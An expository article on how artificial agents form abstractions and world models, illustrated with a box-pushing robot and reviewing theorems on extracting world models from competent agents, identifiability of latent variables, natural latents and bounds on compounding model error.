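# How artificial agents acquire abstractions and come to rely on internal models they cannot directly verify

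## Abstractions, world models and what an agent cannot check

An artificial agent is a computer system that repeatedly takes in information about its surroundings and chooses an action, with each action affecting what it responds to next. Chess programs, warehouse robots and language models that operate a web browser are all agents. Agents that learn from experience rarely meet exactly the same situation twice, so they have to compress their experience into concepts that apply to new situations. Many also acquire an internal model that predicts what their actions will do. An agent can use this model to compare courses of action without carrying them out, which saves time and avoids damage but leaves much of its behaviour resting on predictions nobody has tested.

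Before artificial intelligence was a field, the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that an organism with a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions in its head could try out alternatives before acting. He also warned that any such model must break down somewhere, because it is different from the thing it imitates.

### The basic terms

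Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from numerical rewards. Suppose a robot clears boxes out of a storeroom aisle by pushing them. The *state* is a complete description of the storeroom at one moment, including the weight of each box and the grip of the floor. An *observation* is what the robot's sensors receive, such as a camera image, and an *action* is what the robot does in response, such as a push. *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026), from World Labs, a company that builds models of three-dimensional space, stresses that the agent never sees the state itself. The *reward* is the number the agent receives after acting, such as one point for moving a box, minus a small penalty for each push. A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to choose its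 actions.

The *value* of a policy is the total reward an agent can expect from following it, with later rewards counting for less:

V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here E stands for the average over everything that might happen, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. A reward of 1 received a hundred steps from now counts as about 0.37 now if γ = 0.99, and almost nothing if γ = 0.9. The discount factor therefore sets how far ahead an agent's predictions have to be right.

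A camera image does not reveal weight, so a single observation is a poor guide to what the robot should do. The standard remedy, described in *Monte Carlo Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2012), is for the agent to keep a probability for every possible state, a set known as a belief, and to choose actions based on those probabilities. *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (2025) explains that treating the belief as the state turns the problem into one with nothing hidden. But to update a belief correctly, an agent needs the true probabilities with which states follow one another and produce observations, and a learning agent has only its own estimates of them.

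For this robot, the weight of a box is a *latent variable*, a quantity in a model that the agent never observes but infers from the observations that the quantity helps to predict. In neural networks, latent variables are usually long lists of unnamed numbers.

An *abstraction* is a representation that keeps some distinctions in experience and drops others, so that it can be used in many situations. An abstraction over states groups many situations together. For example, a robot that sorts boxes into "heavy" and "light" drops their colour, labels and exact weight. An abstraction over sequences of actions treats a long run of movements as one unit, such as "go to the door". Such a unit is usually an option, which has a condition for starting, a policy to follow while it runs and a condition for stopping.

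Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, argues that an abstraction should allow near-optimal behaviour, be efficient to learn, and make planning or learning faster. These requirements conflict. An agent that grouped all states together could plan instantly, but its plans would be useless. Keeping every distinction would preserve optimal behaviour but make planning and learning no faster. None of the three requires the abstraction to describe the world accurately, so an inaccurate grouping of states is acceptable if the agent can still learn it efficiently and use it to plan and behave well.

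### World models, built in or implicit

Here, a *world model* is whatever part of an agent predicts how its environment will respond to actions. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, uses the term in a similar sense. He told a podcast, AP reported in June 2026, that a world model enables an agent "to predict the consequences of its own actions". World Labs notes that the term is also used for video generators, physics engines and playable games improvised by a language model.

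Engineers build world models into some agents. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes the usual parts. An encoder compresses raw observations into a small latent state; one well-known 2018 system reduced each 64-by-64-pixel camera frame to 32 numbers. A dynamics model predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action, and another part predicts the reward. Some systems add a decoder that turns latent states back into images, but others plan well without one. The agent can repeatedly feed the dynamics model's output back into it to produce a *rollout*, a sequence of predicted states, and use this to score a plan without carrying it out.

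Other agents have no such component. Engineers train a network to choose good actions, or just to predict the next item in a sequence, and a world model may form inside it. An *implicit world model* is one that researchers can recover from the network's behaviour or its activations (the numbers that pass between its layers), even though no component was built to hold it. Their main tool is the *probe*, a small predictor trained to read a specific quantity, such as the agent's position, from those activations.

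Good performance does not show that an agent has a world model. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out that a lookup table of move sequences could predict every tic-tac-toe board perfectly, but that calling the table a model of the game would not be useful. A successful probe can also mislead. If an equally simple predictor could read the same quantity from the raw input, the network did no work to produce it, so Li and colleagues do not count it as learned. Their definition covers only the representation of the present state and leaves the effects of actions to later work. A network could therefore meet the definition and still lack a world model in the fuller sense, which includes the effects of actions.

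### Four things an agent cannot check

The most obvious gap concerns variables that the agent never observes. No sensor on the storeroom robot reads weight. The robot can test what a weight would lead to, and a wrong latent variable that leads to the right consequences will pass every such test. (Whether enough data of a given kind would fix the latent variables is the problem of identifiability.)

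An agent also cannot directly check predictions about actions it did not take. A world model can predict what would have happened had the agent turned left instead of right, and Zidan and colleagues count this among its main attractions. But the agent turned right, so it cannot observe that outcome. It may be able to turn left later, in a somewhat different situation, and some actions are too costly or dangerous to try even once.

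States the agent has never experienced are a separate problem, because the model may mispredict the effects of actions there even if it has predicted them well many times elsewhere. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* (2025) describes a language model that researchers at Harvard and MIT trained to give directions in Manhattan. Its routes were nearly perfect, but its performance collapsed when the researchers blocked a random 1% of the streets. A system with a consistent street map could have rerouted. Predictions of the distant future have the same problem. Each step of a rollout starts from a predicted state, so errors compound and can lead the rollout into states the agent has never experienced.

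An agent has the most difficulty checking whether its internal code matches the structure of the world. Li and colleagues define this match precisely, using a robot vacuum cleaner as their example. One route maps the real living room directly to a simplified floor plan with the robot's position marked on it. The other goes from the living room through the camera, the network's activations and a simple readout. The network contains the model if both routes produce the same floor plan. A researcher standing in the living room can compare the two, but the vacuum cleaner cannot, because all its information about the room came through the camera.

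*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) uses a different test, which examines how a trained model behaves as it adapts to new tasks, but here too the researchers must first postulate the states that matter. So the check is available to an outside observer who already knows the relevant structure. That structure is easy to specify for a board game, but nobody knows it for most of what a large language model deals with.

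### Reliance

*Reliance* means letting a model's prediction settle an action or a training update without observing the outcome it predicts. If a robot pushes a box because its model predicts the box will move, its reliance on that prediction ends when it sees the result. But if it chose the left-hand box because its model predicted that the right-hand one was less likely to move, the prediction about the right-hand box remains untested. Choosing actions with a model nearly always involves some reliance of this kind. Imagination training involves far more, because the agent improves its policy on rollouts from a learned model instead of on real interaction.

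Philosophers have asked whether people can learn something true in this way. *Learning Through Simulation* (Aronowitz and Lombrozo, 2020) starts with a puzzle about two equally tall glasses, one wide and one thin, filled with water to the same height. If you tip them at the same rate, which spills first? The wide one does. People often answer wrongly, but they often get it right when asked to hold out their hands, close their eyes and imagine tipping the glasses.

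Aronowitz and Lombrozo argue that mental simulation differs from both observation and ordinary inference. It brings in no new evidence from outside. An imagined golf swing shows where the ball would go according to the golfer's present motor model, errors included. People who reason from premises can tell, at least roughly, what their conclusion rests on, but someone who simulates may be unable to say which features of the process led to the answer or what justifies it. On Aronowitz and Lombrozo's account, a single simulation can still yield fragile knowledge by making available something the motor system already encoded. A person who repeats the simulation, varying the set-up and checking some results against the world, also learns what the model depends on and where it can be trusted.

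One could object that people who learn from simulation must be observing their own model and inferring from its reliability that the world agrees with it. Aronowitz and Lombrozo reply that this asks too much, since people seldom know what makes their models reliable. That seems right about people reasoning about glasses of water. It is less reassuring to anyone deciding whether to let a machine act on its rollouts, who would want to know what makes the model reliable. Aronowitz and Lombrozo also use "learning" only for cases where the answer is true. Their account explains how a good model can give knowledge to an agent that cannot see why the model is good, but it offers no way for the agent itself to tell a good model from a bad one.

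In their own examples, correction comes from real outcomes. A golfer whose imagined shots always land too far left finds this out by hitting real balls. They also discuss Hallucinated Replay, a machine-learning method that trains a model on states it wrongly predicted as well as on states that occurred, but the target in that extra training step is an outcome the agent observed. Lombrozo (2024), in *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds*, later drew the parallel with agents that train a policy on data from their own models, where much of the training is not tied to observed outcomes.

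### A robot and some boxes

Suppose the boxes in the storeroom all look alike. Light ones move on 80% of pushes and heavy ones on 10%, and half the boxes are of each kind. The robot pushes a box twice and it stays put. A heavy box does this with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and a light one with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so

P(heavy) = 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.04) ≈ 0.95.

The chance that the next push moves the box is 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.80, or about 13%. In this example, a moved box earns one point and each push subtracts 0.2.

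| Failed pushes so far | P(heavy) | Chance the next push works | Expected gain from pushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 45% | +0.25 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 23% | +0.03 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 13% | −0.07 |

The best policy under this model is to push twice and then leave the box. About one in twenty of the boxes the robot leaves is actually light, which is a small loss if the model is right.

But the policy also determines what the robot sees, and it never sees a third push. In another storeroom, about 29% of the boxes might always move, while the other 71% move on about 23% of pushes. The first two pushes would succeed at the same rates as before, with 45% of boxes moving on the first push, 12.5% on the second, and the rest on neither. A third push would then work about 23% of the time and would be worth making. A robot with the original model would give up on every box after two failed pushes, so trying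 more boxes would never correct the model.

The robot also cannot tell from its pushes what the hidden variable represents. If we replace "heavy" with "stuck to the floor" and "light" with "loose", and keep all the numbers, every calculation above comes out the same. Each push is exactly as likely under one explanation as under the other, so if the robot began by giving them equal odds, it would still do so after a thousand pushes.

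To tell the two explanations apart, the robot has to try something new, such as lifting. If its arm is strong enough for the heaviest box, any box it can't lift must be stuck. Until then the mistake does no harm, because the robot would choose the same pushes under either explanation. The mistake starts to matter when the robot uses the concept for something else, such as deciding which boxes a weak shelf can carry, because a stuck box may be light and a loose one may be very heavy.

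### The questions and the evidence

Research on such agents has to answer four questions. How do abstractions and world models form, and must a capable agent have them? Does reusing an abstraction make it more accurate, or only harder to revise? What justifies trusting a model's predictions where nobody has checked them? And which training methods produce more trustworthy models?

There are several kinds of evidence. Mathematical proofs give exact answers under assumptions that real agents may not meet. In small artificial worlds, researchers know every rule and can compare a network's internal representation with the truth. Other experiments measure whether learning from their own models or reusing stored abstractions improves agents' performance. Observations of large language models come closest to the systems people use, but researchers know the least about what a correct internal representation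 would look like in these models.

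## Proofs about what capable agents must learn

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a simple class of environments, any agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment responds to actions. This challenges the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that an agent needs no internal model, because the world is its own best model and the agent can keep looking at it. Brooks's argument had seemed to gain support when engineers trained agents that cope with many different tasks without a model-building component.

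The "good regulator" theorem of 1970 supposedly showed that anything able to control a system must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that it shows only, under strong assumptions, that such a controller follows a deterministic rule. That rule could prescribe the same action in every state, in which case it would not model the system.

### What the theorem assumes

The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. The current state and the chosen action fix the probability of moving to each possible next state. A world model here is any approximation of all these transition probabilities with bounded error. The agent can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from any mistake. It also observes the state directly, so the theorem doesn't cover cases where an agent's sensors miss part of the state.

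Goals consist of simple conditions, such as being in a certain state or taking a certain action, which the agent must meet now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal combines several conditions in a fixed order, and the number of conditions is the goal's *depth*. A goal can also offer alternatives. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that has to either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault.

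The agent is a deterministic policy that takes a goal and the history so far and returns one action. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any policy could have, where δ is the agent's failure rate. If the best possible policy achieves a goal half the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 45% of the time. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how engineers built or trained the agent.

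### How a choice gives away a probability

Suppose a robot can press a button that opens a door with probability p, after which the door closes again. A researcher wants to know p but can only give the robot goals and watch what it does first. She gives it a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. It can switch on a red light and then press the button ten times, with the door opening at most k times, or it can switch on a green light and then press the button ten times, with the door opening more than k times.

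The robot cannot influence how often the door opens, so it can only bet on the likelier alternative, and the colour of the light shows which one it chose. The researcher repeats the question with different values of k. If p is 0.7, the chance of at most six openings is 35%, so an optimal robot chooses green when k = 6. The chance of at most seven is 62%, so it switches to red when k = 7. Dividing this switching point by the 10 presses gives an estimate of 0.7 for p.

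A less competent robot may switch at slightly the wrong place. With δ = 0.4, it can take the worse side of a bet only if that side is at least 60% as likely to win as the better one. At k = 7 the chances are 62% and 38%, which just meets this condition, so the robot might stay with green and switch at k = 8. At every other value of k it has to choose correctly. The researcher's estimate would then be 0.8 at worst.

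Richens and colleagues turn this into an algorithm that works for every agent and environment meeting their assumptions. It runs through each combination of state, action and outcome to recover all the transition probabilities. It needs only the agent's outputs, not access to its activations.

### Putting numbers into the bound

For a transition with true probability P, the estimate P̂ satisfies

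|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

Each attempt adds two conditions to the goal (reach the button and press it, then obtain the stated result). The light adds one more condition overall, so a goal with fifty attempts has depth 101.

| True probability | Goal depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 101 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 1,001 | 0.1 | 0.024 |
| 0.5 | 101 | 0.9 | 0.22 |
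| 0.5 | 1,001 | 0.9 | 0.071 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 0.1 | 0.015 |

An agent with δ = 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best policy, but if it succeeds at least that often on goals a thousand conditions deep, its policy still determines the probabilities of even-odds transitions to within about seven percentage points. In the last row, the error can be larger than the probability itself, so an agent that meets the competence condition could treat a one-in-a-hundred event as if it never happened. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents with limited horizons need not learn rare transitions, which may be the ones that matter most to anyone worried about rare accidents.

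The result does not hold for agents that look only one step ahead. Such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to produce the desired state next, so it can rank actions without knowing their probabilities. If pressing the button and kicking the door work equally well, either choice is optimal, whether both work 1% of the time or 99%. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can extract any bound on a transition probability from an optimal one-step policy. The agent's choice may still show that pressing works at least as well as kicking.

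One experiment tested the extraction algorithm on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. With goals of depth 50, the recovered model's average error was 0.157 after the agents had 500 steps of experience and 0.034 after 10,000. All the agents failed completely on some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the algorithm still worked because their average performance was good. The agents planned with an explicit learned model that the algorithm could not see, so the experiment tests the algorithm but does not show whether agents built without a model acquire one.

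### Randomness, hidden states and changed environments

Real agents often choose actions at random and cannot observe everything in their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases. An agent that picks its first action by tossing a coin will choose the better side of every two-way bet half the time, so it can reach δ = 0.5 while knowing nothing. The extended theorem therefore requires δ below 0.5, and its guarantee is weaker. With p = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and fifty attempts, the largest possible error rises from 0.075 to about 0.12.

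He also shows that much simpler bets are enough if the agent does not randomise. A researcher can ask the robot to choose between a run of openings and a run of failures, instead of using a bet like "at most seven openings in ten", which covers many possible sequences. With p = 0.7, an optimal robot chooses three openings in a row (34%) over a single failure (30%), but chooses the single failure over four openings in a row (24%). Those two choices show that p is between 0.68 and 0.72.

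The extension to hidden states holds even if every state looks identical to the agent, which could then never find out where it is. Cifuentes explains that this is possible because the goals still refer to the true states. For example, a blindfolded robot can bet on how often a door will open, wander about pressing things at random until it has pressed the button often enough, and win without learning that it won. There is no time limit, so moving at random works as well as any other method. The robot needs to know p to choose its side of the bet, but the proof does not show how it could have learned p. Cifuentes also notes that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent might not need the true probabilities. His theorem therefore gives no reason to expect agents to work out hidden variables from their observations.

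A different kind of generality, performing well even when the environment itself changes (distributional shift), requires more knowledge. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent with low regret (a small shortfall compared with the best policy) across a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates its data. For an optimal agent, the model is exact.

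The difference matters when two variables change within the same step. Suppose the pressure in a boiler and the needle on its gauge always rise together. An agent can pursue any goal in that boiler room if it knows how likely each combination of pressure and needle position is. Those probabilities are compatible with either variable causing the other to change. If someone jams the needle, however, the agent has to know which is the cause. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

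### From "extractable" to "used"

The 2025 theorem shows that an observer can calculate the transition probabilities from the agent's policy. The agent therefore has an implicit world model as defined here, but the theorem does not show that the agent uses this model to make decisions, and Richens and colleagues do not claim that it does.

The extraction algorithm would work just as well on an enormous table listing the right action for every goal and history as on an agent that plans, because it uses only the answers. But the table predicts nothing. The algorithm varies k, finds the switch and divides by the number of attempts, and nothing in the table combines those answers. If Li and colleagues are right not to count a lookup table for tic-tac-toe as a model of the game, this table should not count as a model either.

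Plausibly, no real agent could store such a table. The number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so a network with a limited number of weights has to compress, and it could do this by learning the transition probabilities and working out the answers from them. But this argument depends on how networks learn, which is not part of the proof. The proof also uses only about n goals for each transition, few enough to memorise in a small environment.

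The theorem also assumes the agent is competent, so it is of limited use to an agent that cannot check its predictions. If nobody has ever pressed the button, the robot's policy contains a good estimate of p only if the robot already bets well on the button, and nobody can establish that without pressing it or knowing p some other way. The theorem is more useful in reverse, because it implies that an agent that has not learned how the door behaves will do badly on some long goal involving the door.

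Richens and colleagues describe a variant that may help with oversight. If an observer assumes only that the agent acts nearly optimally according to its own model, the same algorithm recovers that model, including its errors. The observer could then compare the model with real data. The variant assumes from the start that the agent has a model and acts on it.

Researchers usually test whether an agent uses a representation by altering the representation and checking whether the agent behaves as if the world had changed. Richens and colleagues warn that this can be circular, because by the 2024 theorem an agent that adapts well to interventions must already have a causal model. This seems less of a problem when researchers measure how well the agent adapts than when they assume it adapts well.

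### A model of what?

Even a model that an agent does use may not be a model of its environment. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, distinguish three kinds of model. An environment model predicts observations for any actions. An agent model predicts the agent's actions for any observations. A joint model predicts only the actions and observations that occur when this agent acts in this environment.

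For each of the three, Baltieri and colleagues construct the smallest adequate model by treating two histories as the same state whenever they lead to the same predictions. The resulting models can differ enormously in size. In their example, the environment hides a bit, 0 or 1. One action resets the bit by a fair coin toss, the other leaves it alone, and after either action the agent receives a noisy reading of the bit. If readings are right 80% of the time, one reading of 1 after a reset makes the bit 80% likely to be 1, two in a row make it 94% and three make it 98%. There is no limit to how many times in a row the bit can be left alone, and each further matching reading would produce a new degree of belief, so a complete environment model needs infinitely many states.

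If this environment is connected to a simple controller that resets the bit, leaves it alone once or twice, and then resets it again, long runs of readings no longer occur. A joint model with five states predicts everything that does occur. Baltieri and colleagues also define a restricted environment model, which covers only actions the controller might take and returns an error for the rest. They prove that the joint model always determines this restricted model. In this example, the restricted model has six states, including the error state.

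A network trained on recordings of this controller could predict them perfectly with five states, yet have no prediction for a fourth reading without a reset. It would pass any test on new recordings of the same controller, but it would lack the predictions about untaken actions that people want from world models. This may be one reason some networks predict well with incoherent models. Baltieri and colleagues argue that before asking whether a network's latent state is a belief about the world, researchers should ask which of the three models it belongs to.

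The agents in the 2025 theorem need more than a joint model of one routine, because their goals require many different courses of action. An agent that does only one job does not need to learn what would happen if it behaved differently.

### Which variables can data fix?

Every theorem so far assumes that the list of states is given. The robot and the researcher use the same variables, such as buttons and doors, and the only question is whether the robot has learned the probabilities. A network that learns from camera images has to form its own variables, and many different sets may fit the same images.

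Researchers call a representation *disentangled* if each of its variables tracks one of the separate factors behind the data, such as an object's colour or position. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can find such a representation for arbitrary data from observations alone, however many there are.

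A small case shows why. Suppose two independent factors, z₁ and z₂, determine every image, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define two new variables:

u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The variables u and v are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A learner that uses u and v, and converts them back to predict an image, will predict the same images with the same frequencies as one that uses z₁ and z₂. But raising z₁ by 1 raises both u and v by about 0.71, so neither new variable corresponds to a single factor. Infinitely many such mixtures exist, and no number of images can rule any of them out. *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021) gives the general construction, in which a change in any one true factor changes all the alternative variables.

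The proof applies to independent factors, though *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) predicts a similar result for dependent ones. It also concerns arbitrary data, and real data may have structure that leads some learning methods to the true factors. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) therefore concludes only that learners need some form of supervision or helpful biases. A method that succeeds does so partly because of that supervision or those biases, and no one can confirm from the images alone that they were the right ones.

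Several kinds of extra information can restore identifiability, the most direct being an *intervention*. If someone holds z₁ at zero, u becomes z₂/√2 and v becomes −z₂/√2, so each now determines the other. The true factors stay independent under this intervention, so a learner that looks for variables with that property can reject u and v.

Changes over time can serve the same purpose without any intervention. Suppose z₁ changes slowly, with a correlation of 0.9 between one image and the next, and z₂ changes quickly, with a correlation of 0.1. The current value of z₁ still carries no information about the next value of z₂. But the current value of u has a correlation of (0.9 − 0.1)/2 = 0.4 with the next value of v, which reveals that u and v are mixtures. If both factors changed at the same speed, this correlation would be zero and time would not help.

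An *auxiliary label* is an extra fact recorded with each image, such as whether it was taken by day or at night. Suppose the variance of z₁ rises to 4 at night while that of z₂ stays at 1. Then u and v have a correlation of 0.6 in the night images, and only the true factors are independent both by day and at night.

In all these cases, the data do not determine the order of the factors or which direction counts as positive, but this ambiguity is harmless. A more serious problem is that the learner has to assume that the true factors are the ones that stay independent, or that an intervention changed only one of them. An agent that can act is better placed than one that only watches, but many actions change several things at once.

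*When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) proves that a preference for simplicity can also lead a learner to the right variables if it has many tasks. The proof covers variables that equal +1 or −1, and measures how complicated a task is by its *degree*, the largest number of variables that must be multiplied together to express the answer. Suppose the true variables are z₁ and z₂, two independent fair coins. A learner could instead use w₁ = z₁ and w₂ = z₁z₂, which are also independent fair coins, so both descriptions fit the data equally well.

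The tasks can distinguish the true variables from the alternative ones. If the learner sometimes has to report z₁ and sometimes z₂, both tasks have degree 1 in the true variables. In the alternative variables, z₂ is w₁w₂, which has degree 2, so a learner biased towards low degree will favour the true variables. A single task might not be enough. Reporting z₁, for example, has degree 1 in both sets of variables. If the only task were to report z₁z₂, the alternative variables would give the simpler solution, and the learner would choose them instead. The proof therefore assumes that the network is biased towards low-degree solutions and that it is trained on a range of tasks that are mostly low-degree in the true variables.

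This result makes precise the common hope that training on many tasks will lead a network to the real structure of the world. Its weak point is the assumption about the tasks. Many useful questions in physics do become simple in the right variables. But people choose the training tasks, and a convenient human summary could express those tasks at a lower degree than the variables that produce the data.

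### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when two agents with different latent variables are guaranteed to be able to translate between them, rather than trying to find the one true set of variables. They start from the problem that two models can make exactly the same testable predictions and yet have completely different internal structures. They associate this problem with the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who discussed it in "On Empirically Equivalent Systems of the World" (1975).

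Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, such as the gas in two distant corners of a container. Each of them has a latent variable such that, once you know it, learning X₁ doesn't help you predict X₂ any further. Wentworth and Lorell call this condition *mediation*. Their other condition, *redundancy*, is that you can work out the latent variable from either part alone. A *natural latent* satisfies both. Temperature comes close in a gas at equilibrium, because you can measure it in any corner and, once you know it, the detailed molecular motions in the two corners are approximately independent.

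If Alice's latent variable is natural, any latent variable Bob uses must determine it. Bob's variable fully explains the connection between X₁ and X₂, so it must contain all the information they share. Alice's variable consists entirely of shared information, because she can read it off either part. The converse also holds, because Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable, or X₂. To guarantee a translation in both cases, Alice must be able to work out her variable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is redundancy. So under these assumptions, natural latents are the only ones with a guaranteed translation.

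Wentworth and Lorell illustrate approximation with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails won, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The second batch nearly always shows which side won the first. The average remaining uncertainty about the first winner is 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss, and most of it comes from coins that are close to fair. By the theorem, anyone who knows the coin's bias can work out the winner of the first batch with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

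The winning side is not itself a natural latent. If one batch contains 900 heads, the other will probably have about 900 too, and the fact that heads won does not explain why the counts are so close. The coin's bias does explain it, and 1,000 flips are enough to estimate the bias to within about 0.03, so the bias is approximately a natural latent over the two batches.

Often no natural latent exists. Suppose the hidden bit from the earlier example has two readings, each right 80% of the time. The bit fully explains the connection between the readings, but a single reading still leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about it, so redundancy fails badly. If Bob used the first reading as his latent variable, Alice could not recover her bit from it. With hundreds of readings on each side, the bit would be very nearly natural. Natural latents depend on the same information appearing in many places.

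Wentworth and Lorell suggest that natural latents may help explain why people learn words from a handful of examples and why different neural networks seem to develop similar representations. A system that must pass information through a bottleneck benefits from keeping only what connects the parts, and a natural latent is the smallest variable that captures that information. They offer this as an intuition and have not proved that training finds such variables.

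The theorem answers Quine in a limited but useful range of cases. If two models both fully explain the connection between the same two parts of the world, they must agree on whether a natural latent exists, however much they differ elsewhere. This condition is demanding, because a person and a machine must make the same predictions about those parts and divide the world in the same places. The guarantee also holds in only one direction, since Bob's variable determines Alice's natural one but may contain much more than hers. Each determines the other only if both are natural. Even then, Alice and Bob still have to discover which of their variables correspond.

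Much of Quine's problem also remains unsolved outside the chosen observations. The storeroom robot, for example, cannot tell "heavy" from "stuck to the floor" until it tries to lift something.

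## Proofs about how far an imperfect model can be trusted

Suppose an agent has found the right variables, and its model of how they change is only slightly wrong. Whether it can rely on this model depends largely on how far ahead it plans, because errors compound with each predicted step.

### How errors grow over a rollout

Take an environment without chance, and a model whose prediction for a single step is never off by more than a distance d. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a limit on the error after k steps, for a rollout that starts in the correct state and uses the same actions as the real agent:

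error after k steps ≤ d(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹)

Here L is the environment's *Lipschitz constant*, the largest factor by which one real step can multiply the distance between two states. Each step can therefore multiply any existing error in the predicted state by up to L, and the model's new prediction adds at most d more.

Suppose a model predicts a ball's position to within 1 millimetre per step, and each step multiplies the gap between nearby paths by at most L. If the ball is settling at the bottom of a bowl, nearby paths draw together, so L might be 0.9 and the error never exceeds 10 millimetres. If L is 1, the error can reach 50 millimetres after 50 steps. On top of a dome, where small differences grow, L might be 1.1, and the error can reach 1.16 metres after 50 steps. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) derives the same three patterns from the Lipschitz constant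 of the learned model, which engineers can examine directly.

An agent can also avoid feeding predictions back into the model by using one that predicts the outcome of a whole sequence of actions at once. Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019) trained such a model in *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, and it led to better choices than a one-step model. But with four possible actions, there are over a million ten-step sequences, so the model has to generalise from a small fraction of them.

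### The simulation lemma

When chance is involved, a model can be wrong about probabilities. The usual measure of this error is the *total-variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the environment give to any set of next states. If a box moves on 80% of pushes and the model predicts 79%, the distance for that push is 0.01. Let δ be the largest such distance over all states and actions.

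At each step, the model and the environment keep at least 1 − δ of the probability they still share, so after t steps they share at least (1 − δ)ᵗ. With δ = 0.01, this lower bound is about 37% after 100 steps. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) uses a simpler bound that subtracts δ from the shared probability at each step, so by then the two could share nothing.

The *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, converts errors in a model into errors in the value of a policy. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the usual form, which in the notation used here is

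|V − V̂| ≤ ρ/(1 − γ) + γδ/(1 − γ)²

V is the real value of a policy from some starting state, and V̂ is its value in the model. As before, γ is the discount factor. The largest error in the expected reward for a single step is ρ. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no value can exceed 1/(1 − γ), called the *effective horizon*. The horizon is squared in the last term because the model can go wrong at any step, and each mistake can affect all the rewards after it.

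Lobel and Parr show that this bound overstates the damage. The usual proof lets the model misplace a fresh δ of probability at every step, even when it has none left to misplace. By keeping track of the shared probability instead, they obtain

|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ρ)/(1 − γ(1 − δ))

With γ = 0.99, the highest possible value is 100. If the model predicts rewards perfectly, the two bounds are as follows.

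| Largest probability error δ | Usual bound on the value error | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 50 |
| 0.05 | 495 | 83 |

The usual bound is useless in the last row, since no value can be wrong by more than 100. Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches the new bound exactly, so it cannot be tightened without further assumptions. In this case, the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever in the real environment, but the model gives each step a probability δ of leading to a state with no reward and no exit. This error acts like extra discounting, so with γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the model's effective horizon is about 50 steps instead of 100.

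An agent usually wants to use the model to choose a policy, and the loss from that choice can be twice the bound, because the model may undervalue the best policy by the full bound and overvalue another by the same amount. With δ = 0.001, the agent could lose up to 18 points out of 100 by choosing the policy that looks best in the model.

The same method applies to abstractions over actions. Lobel and Parr consider an agent that replaces ideal options with approximate ones. Their bound depends on the number of states in which an option might end, because small errors in the probability of ending in each state add up. With 101 states and γ = 0.99, an error of 0.0001 in the discounted probability of ending in each state can reduce the value by half the maximum.

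### Errors that do no harm

The simulation lemma treats all model errors of the same size alike, but many errors don't change the value of any policy. A model is *value equivalent* for a set of policies if it gives each policy its true value in every state. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) calls this "proper" value equivalence to distinguish it from an earlier definition. That definition compared single steps of the value calculation, and only a perfect model could satisfy its strictest form.

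A value-equivalent model can be wrong about anything that never affects reward. If the storeroom robot earns points only for moving boxes, its model may predict that the walls change colour every second. Errors can also cancel out: if an action always leads to a state worth 5, the model may predict an even chance of states worth 4 and 6. Grimm and colleagues show a value-equivalent model of a grid of four rooms. In the model, the agent often moves diagonally, which the real grid forbids, but every policy still has its correct value.

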